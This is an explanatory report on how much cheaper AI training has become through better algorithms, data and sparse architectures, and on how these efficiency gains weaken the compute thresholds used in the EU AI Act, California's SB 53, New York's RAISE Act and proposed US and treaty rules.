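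Nobody has published a model near the frontier that was trained on neuromorphic hardware or trained with spikes. Converting the largest model discussed here, the 76-billion-parameter version of SpikingBrain, took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The conversion ran on several hundred GPUs and started from a transformer that had already learned most of what the converted model needed.

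## How much cheaper capability has become, and why

Sparse architecture is one of several changes that have lowered the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of ability. Over the same years, developers also found better optimisers, better ways to divide compute between parameters and training text, and much better training text. To work out how much sparse architecture contributed, researchers have to measure all of these changes in the same unit.

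The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If a dense model takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a mixture-of-experts model reaches it with 10²⁴, the gain is 3. Effective compute is the FLOP count multiplied by the gain, so the mixture-of-experts run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured against dense models.

The gain from a new training method may depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function f of compute, so that training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. Unless f is constant, a single figure such as "3 times" is incomplete without the scale at which it holds.

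Because the gain counts only FLOP, it misses some savings in time. FlashAttention runs ordinary attention two to four times faster by reading memory in better-sized pieces. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts its gain at 1 because the arithmetic stays the same. Software that moves tokens between experts faster also has a gain of 1, however much time it saves.

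### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3, and by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period.

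Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and assumes that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for everything that makes one model better than another at equal compute. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k came out at 0.168. A year's rise in b was therefore worth as much as adding 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 to the logarithm of compute, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. For the models with the highest b at each date, the factor was 9.

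Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For each of a series of levels, he drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute used to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year.

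In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho also raises his figure, guessing a factor of about 10 per year when post-training is included.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Test scores, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Test scores with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (forecast) |
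| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

A capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3.7 × 10²³ after three years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, and 10²² if it fell 10-fold a year. If it fell 60-fold a year, the capability would take 4.6 × 10¹⁹, less than Xiao and colleagues used for a test model with a billion parameters. The 60-fold rate can hardly last long.

The estimates are also based on models from before 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

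### Why the estimates differ

Ho's 2024 paper covered only pretraining. Test scores also rise when a developer trains a model to reason, or chooses training text that resembles the tests. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 on tests of science and mathematics, though they used much more compute to answer each question.

Scher's figure also measures catch-up rather than progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how soon a later model matches an earlier one using less compute. Followers have an advantage because they know that level of capability is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on text that the earlier model wrote.

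Training a small model on a larger one's output, known as distillation, can produce very large gains in compute efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, a 33-fold gain. But the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho points out that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't raise the highest level available.

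Scher's average also depends heavily on a few models. He gave weight to nine capability levels, with slopes ranging from 9 to 30,000 times a year. The highest slope comes from six models released within seven months of 2025. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57 to 25 times a year.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two famously wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44× per year and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's forecast for one capability level implies a 13-fold fall in compute over a year. Scher also thought that quite likely, so they disagree less than the headline suggests. The median of 16× is the safer number to take from this work.

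Ho's 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, a weakness he acknowledges. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

Growing compute can also inflate the figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how AI companies probably calculate their yearly gains. A company trains its 2025 model on 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model on 3 × 10²⁵. It works out that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead trains with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. The methods are the same in both calculations, but the first gain is larger because the newer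 methods benefit more from extra compute.

### Magic's fifty-fold gain

The largest recent claim comes from *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The paper reports that Magic's recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The training run used around half as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, and Magic puts its cost at about half a million dollars. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, which predicted text better than every open base model Magic tested.

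Magic trained models of several sizes and measured how well each predicted text kept out of training. The score is bits per byte, the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the text, so that models with different tokenisers can be compared. Magic fitted a curve to its own models' scores and used it to estimate how much compute they would need to match each competitor. The table shows how many times that amount each competitor used.

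| Held-out text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The gain is largest in computer science, which fits Magic's aim of automating coding and AI research. The company chose to give less priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Results in the last row vary most between competitors, perhaps because Kimi K3 wrote the solutions and some models had probably trained on more text of that kind than others.

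Small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. On private code, Magic's model at around 10²³ FLOP scored 0.202 bits per byte, and the one with ten times the compute scored 0.194. At that end of the curve, an error of 0.004, or 2% of the score, would change the estimated gain about threefold. Magic ran the comparison itself, on test sets it had built, but it removed documents that overlapped with its training text, extracted the test text with different software from that used for training, and had another company check the competitors' scores. Even so, the figure of 50 could easily be off by a factor of two or three, though the gain would still be very large.

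Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Small savings can compound to a gain this large, since about 21 changes that each save a sixth of the compute would together cut compute about 50-fold. Magic does not say how much each kind of change contributed, but it reports that many ideas that improved tiny models failed on large ones.

### Better text against better models

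Ho doubts that model design alone can explain the higher yearly rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the progress came from better training text.

In September 2026 D. Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates the effect of better model recipes from that of better training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took an openly published recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest size, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text brought a gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025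 recipe brought 3.7.

The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 text, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and uses trained classifiers to pick out the pages that help a model most.

Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain combine mostly independently, but their yearly figures suggest some overlap. Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years. If the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times were fully independent, the combined gain would be about 44 times.

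The experiment provides no evidence about mixture-of-experts models. The recipes Patel and Han name, including GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and OLMo 2, are all dense, and their list of changes in model design includes neither mixture-of-experts nor sparse attention. Their texts were 2,048 tokens long, so sparse attention would have saved almost nothing. A mixture-of-experts design might also have helped little at 10¹⁹ FLOP, since Li and colleagues found that their smallest mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense ones.

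Patel and Han see this as a limit of the measure too. They think new model designs, such as mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, when training might otherwise have become unstable or run out of memory and bandwidth. They also expect text quality to matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold at the frontier.

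### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all in small runs but a lot in large ones. They class the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples include rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range.

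Sanderson and colleagues tested the idea on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The gain from sparse attention rose from 0.52 in the smaller model, where it roughly doubled the compute needed, to 0.96 in the larger one, which fits the theory. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes shrank, from 1.87 to 1.35 for rotary embeddings and from 1.84 to 1.42 for layer normalisation. Two models so close in size are weak evidence, and they didn't train a mixture-of-experts model.

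Gundlach and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they trained models across a wide range of sizes. They compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design that came before, and fitted the same curve to both:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was about 8 in the smaller runs and 29 in the larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

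The other change whose value grows with scale corrected a mistake in how to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that parameters and training text should grow about equally. Following the 2020 recommendation made little difference in small runs, but it raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

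Counting all sources, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. Because the gains multiply, dividing the total fairly among the sources requires logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2 | 9% |
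| All other changes they included | 1.3 | 3% |

The figure in the last row is small partly because improvements overlap. Separate tests of four changes that developers made to the transformer after 2017 implied a combined gain of 3.55, but the four changes together gave a gain of 1.33.

The total is uncertain because it extrapolates across several orders of magnitude from these models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter puts the total anywhere from 485 to 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues also left out better training text because they considered its effect too uncertain. The transformer still accounts for most of the total under all of these changes.

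The measured gain also depends on the comparison point. If developers had trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models with no further improvement in method, their gain would have grown by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at a factor of 2 relative to dense transformers. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come partly from old discoveries whose benefits increase as budgets grow.

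### What it takes to find an improvement

If gains grow with scale, researchers may need a lot of compute to notice them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper.

The compute used to develop these advances varied widely. Nine took almost none, usually because they made the same calculation run faster and could be checked without training a full model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those for DeepSeekMoE, the design with many small experts, took 1.19 × 10²³, about 3,000 times as much. DeepSeek's rule for balancing experts with biases took less than DeepSeekMoE, at 2.8 × 10²¹.

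About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than GPT-2's training took, or if each team had only eight H100 chips. But the compute used for innovations that needed real training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more compute than they indicate, though researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The list shows fairly clearly that the sparse designs in use today came from its high-compute end. Even so, the DeepSeekMoE experiments took about 1% of the compute later used to pretrain V4-Pro.

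### How much sparse architecture can claim

Published estimates of the compute-efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models range from 2x to 11x, and the highest are the least reliable. Sanderson and colleagues get 11x by comparing the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 with those for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, so their figure includes the effect of every other difference between the two models. Their 7x figure compares Google's Switch Transformer with a dense model that uses the same FLOP per token. This keeps the dense model small, but a developer with seven times the compute would train a larger one. They also cite a closer match, where a DeepSeekMoE model equalled the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5x.

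Gundlach and colleagues chose a twofold gain as an upper limit, mostly from older comparisons. Steven Byrnes raised this to threefold in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, lists several refinements that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including layers with 256 or more small experts. Marin achieved a 3.6-fold speedup in practice, though its recipe may have changed in other ways too. Together, these sources seem to best support a twofold to fourfold gain.

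Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the 2022 correction. If mixture of experts accounts for a factor of 2 to 3, it makes up 30% to 48% of that gain on a log scale, probably more than any other single change. Including Patel and Han's factor of 12 for better text raises the total to 120 and lowers the share from mixture of experts to between 14% and 23%. This is a rough estimate because the periods don't match exactly and the gains overlap, but it is hard to get the share above a third without relying on the confounded comparisons.

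Magic's result supports the same conclusion. Its 50-fold gain is over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which already leaves 97% of its parameters unused for each token, so the switch from dense to mixture-of-experts models can't explain any of the gain. Magic may have found a better way to use experts, but most of the gain probably came from something else.

Sparse attention contributes even less to pretraining efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 4.8- to 7-fold gain, but they base this largely on speedups of the attention step or of a training iteration. On texts of 4,096 tokens, even a perfect design would save only 7% of the FLOP. Savings are larger on long texts, but none of the yearly estimates measures them separately. No developer has trained a model near the frontier with sparse weights or neuromorphic chips, so neither has contributed to frontier capability so far.

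The main uncertainty is whether the gain from experts keeps growing with compute. Davidson illustrates such growth with invented gains of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the gain grows at small scales, where experts went from hurting to helping. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at frontier scale, because it would require training a dense model that large just to measure how much worse it performs.

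## Compute thresholds and what efficiency does to them

As AI models need less compute to train, laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute become less reliable. These laws set compute thresholds, above which legal duties or a ban apply. The thresholds that governments had adopted or were considering in December 2026 range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with abilities that once required 10²⁶ FLOP may now fall far below the threshold that lawmakers set with those abilities in mind.

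### Why regulators count operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

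Regulators would rather target dangerous abilities directly, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it or even released it, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a large training run starts, because it has to set aside the chips in advance. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that compute is an objective number that others can verify after training. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

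Large runs are also easy to detect. Belfield calculated that if 2024 trends continued, a frontier run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, enough for a city of a million people. Governments would need to watch only five to ten companies, which buy their chips through a supply chain where many steps have one to three suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual summary that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. "Excludable" means that a government can keep someone from getting advanced chips, which it can hardly do with a published method or a copied file.

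Belfield's case depends on scale continuing to matter, and Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make it much weaker. Ansari points out that governments rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

### The lines in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main consequence |
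|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | in force | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | in force | risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | in force | public reports on models, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | takes effect in January 2027 | similar to California |
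| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | bill before the House | public reports, with audits for the largest developers |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | proposal | ban on training |

The EU has the most detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is only a guide, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech is exempt, and an unusually versatile model below it is covered.

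The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. That can be before training begins, because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute beforehand. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and meet the Act's duties for such models while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

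As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include in the total all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models (models that score another model's answers) and the recomputation of activations. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, and an estimate is acceptable if it is accurate to within 30%.

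The Commission's formula for training compute, 6 × total parameters × tokens, applies only to dense models. For other designs, including sparse ones, developers count the operations in an actual pass through the network, which excludes inactive experts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the dense formula would give a figure 33 times higher.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law follows California's closely after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature.

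No federal threshold is in force. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, and it was referred to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The bill adds revenue and spending tests to the 10²⁶ threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every developer above the threshold would publish a report on each new model it deploys. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A licensed outside organisation would continuously assess the safeguards of developers that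 reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

The strictest proposal is an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, outlines how such a ban would work. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would weaken the limit. People could keep using existing models.

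### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other models beside the lines

V4-Pro's pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares it with other models from earlier sections. The GPT-4 figure is Belfield's, and the figures for Magic's models follow from the company's claim to match V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP.

| Model | Estimated pretraining FLOP | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
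|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| Magic, larger model (2026) | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 2% |
| Magic, smaller model (2026) | about 2 × 10²³ | 2% | 0.2% |

V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate omits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the final model, which count toward the EU threshold, as well as some compute that doesn't, such as recomputed activations and abandoned experiments. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to reach the threshold, and V4-Pro uses that much to train on about a trillion tokens or to generate about three trillion. The full total is therefore probably above the EU threshold. Reaching the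 Californian threshold would take ten times the pretraining compute.

V4-Pro's sparse design matters for the EU threshold but hardly at all for California's. If mixture of experts brings a twofold to fourfold gain in training efficiency, an equally good dense model would have taken roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is clearly above the EU threshold, where V4-Pro itself is borderline, but still well below California's.

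V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 but used about half the compute, so the threshold puts them in the wrong order. Magic's smaller model predicts code and research papers about as well as V4-Pro's base version does, at 2% of the EU threshold. Even if Magic overstates its efficiency gain threefold, matching V4-Pro would take only 6% of the threshold. Scher's treaty would make it illegal to train any model in the table except Magic's smaller one.

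### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is

years = ln(old compute / new compute) / ln(g)

The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and uses the yearly rates from the previous section.

| Yearly gain | Needs 10²⁵ after | Needs 10²⁴ after | Needs 10²³ after |
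|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The 60-fold rate is probably too high and the 3-fold rate too low, for the reasons given in the previous section. At rates in between, an ability that now requires a training run above California's threshold would require one below the EU's threshold within about a year.

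Sparse architecture accounts for a modest part of this efficiency progress. It provides a one-time gain of two- to fourfold, equal to about 8 to 15 months of progress at the rate of 3-fold a year. Developers who already use mixture-of-experts models don't get that gain again.

Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models from the leading developers. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, which would keep the rules focused on a few leading companies. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models with the same abilities would instead have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

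Lawmakers have given officials different powers to make that choice:

- In the EU, the Commission can adjust the thresholds by a delegated act, a change that doesn't require amending the law itself. The purpose includes accounting for better algorithms and more efficient hardware.
- In California, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.
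- Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could only raise it.

The federal bill tells the Under Secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to do so. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 100-fold between one review and the next.

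### The critics' case

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a widely cited critique of compute thresholds. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Developers also improve models through methods that use little training compute, such as instruction tuning and tool use. Her main evidence includes the many small models that outperform much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter models that had overtaken Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters.

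That comparison somewhat overstates the problem because it uses parameters rather than compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on over four times as much text as Falcon 180B, so Falcon used only about five times as much FLOP. A fivefold gap in the wrong direction is still a serious error for a threshold, though about what one would expect from a year or so of progress.

Barnett accepts that compute is the best thing to limit but worries about how long limits will work. A training threshold works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Progress in algorithms undermines both conditions. Governments first have to lower the threshold as dangerous models become possible below it, and then have to monitor smaller clusters as those become sufficient to train such models. In the extreme case where a single consumer graphics card is enough, Barnett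 thinks compute-based governance would probably be infeasible.

Dispersed training also loosens the tie between large runs and large clusters, and one proposed answer is to register clusters by their total memory.

### A first filter that regulators can update

Defenders of compute thresholds usually claim less for them than critics assume. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that compute doesn't track every risk and that algorithmic innovation could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs. They propose an updatable threshold as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Evaluators then test what those models can do. A harmless model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer. Dangerous models below it are the serious failures, because the filter doesn't select them for testing.

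A compute threshold works as a filter only if it is kept up to date, and legislatures are slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an arrangement in which Congress writes a definition into the statute and an agency issues a more technical one that it can revise. The agency generally couldn't override the statute, so Congress would have to leave enough room for revisions from the start.

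Arguably, efficiency weakens thresholds less than it seems to. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of cheaper capability. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, can reach a higher level with the same budget.

If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a leading company that trains with 10²⁷ FLOP moves to 10²⁸ in effective compute, and a smaller one that trains with 10²⁵ moves to 10²⁶. The smaller company can now do what used to take ten times as much compute, but it is still a hundred times behind. New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore tend to appear first in the largest runs, which remain above the compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest developers should test for emerging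 risks and share what they find, and that governments should use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it.

The evidence that leaders and followers gain equally from efficiency improvements is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, which would widen the leader's margin. Distillation helps followers more, since they can learn from a model that someone else paid to build. Leaders also need to know about a method to benefit from it. About half of the pretraining innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more compute than GPT-2's training, so a small team could well find the next one first. If the team publishes its method, the leaders can copy it within months, but a company like Magic, which reports its results without explaining its methods, may keep an advantage for longer.

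### When the danger is a fixed level of ability

Pilz and colleagues' argument is strongest where being ahead is what matters, as in economic or military competition. It is weaker for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because that help is just as dangerous when better models exist.

The same formula gives the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point where a smaller developer can train one:

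years = ln(leader's compute / smaller developer's compute) / ln(g)

If the leading developer first reaches a capability with 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP reaches it 6.3 years later at a 3-fold yearly efficiency gain, 3 years later at a 10-fold gain and 1.7 years later at a 60-fold gain. Cheaper chips and larger budgets shorten these delays. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP is fairly inexpensive at today's prices. Magic put the cost of its larger model, which used about twice that much compute, at $4 million.

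A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP helps in this example, since regulators would learn about the leader's model and could start preparing. How much that helps depends on the danger. Software makers can patch many security flaws within weeks once they know about them, while a new vaccine and the means to distribute it can take years. But the threshold doesn't cover the later model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer would have no duty to test it or report on it in the US.

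The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This standard doesn't change as models improve. However, the bill's strongest power, an emergency order to stop a model's development or use, applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't use the order against a dangerous model below it.

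The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the level to change as models improve. A model that matched the leaders of 2026 would be less likely to qualify in 2029, even if people could do as much harm with it. Raising the EU's compute threshold would therefore be consistent with the law's definition of risk, but it would leave dangers from older capabilities to other laws.

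Lowering the threshold would catch the later models, but at some point compute no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The European Commission justifies its 10²³ FLOP threshold with a list of eight ordinary models of about a billion parameters, most of them language models. One of these, a language model with one billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times as much as Magic's smaller model, which predicts code about as well as V4-Pro. Any threshold low enough to catch Magic's model would also catch many small models that pose no comparable danger, so regulators would need another test to tell them apart.

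So the defence mostly holds for rules meant to give early warning. It doesn't hold for rules meant to keep a particular capability from becoming available, unless regulators keep lowering the threshold and accept that it will cover more harmless models each time.

### Compute that training thresholds miss

Training thresholds largely fail to account for what happens after release. V4-Pro, for example, does far better on hard mathematics when it can write longer answers, with no change in its training. Barnett suggests that a dangerous amount of inference might be possible only on large clusters that governments would already monitor. This is plausible for tasks that need millions of long attempts, but a few hundred attempts at one hard problem need very little compute. For rules that use the threshold as a filter, this is fairly simple to fix, because evaluators can test a model at its most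 thorough setting.

Distillation also separates a model's ability from its own training compute. The EU does not count the compute that went into the teacher model. By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A distilled model rarely exceeds its teacher, so regulators who have examined the teacher know roughly what to expect, but they can't assume that the teacher's safeguards have carried over.

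### Options that governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they decided to some years from now. The paper sorts the ways they could lose that option into four groups: losing track of chips, thresholds that no longer work, the creation of dangerous models, and politics. Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse. If someone defeated the monitoring on their chips, governments could recover by inspecting the hardware or switching it off. Distributed training would be difficult to undo, and algorithmic progress almost impossible, because researchers would still know the better methods.

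Creating a dangerous model is close to irreversible. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a small cluster to run, so governments would have to watch far more hardware once it existed. No government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte and training leaves copies on many chips. For these reasons, Barnett wants training limited before such a model exists, and the proposed treaty sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that several published models have already passed.

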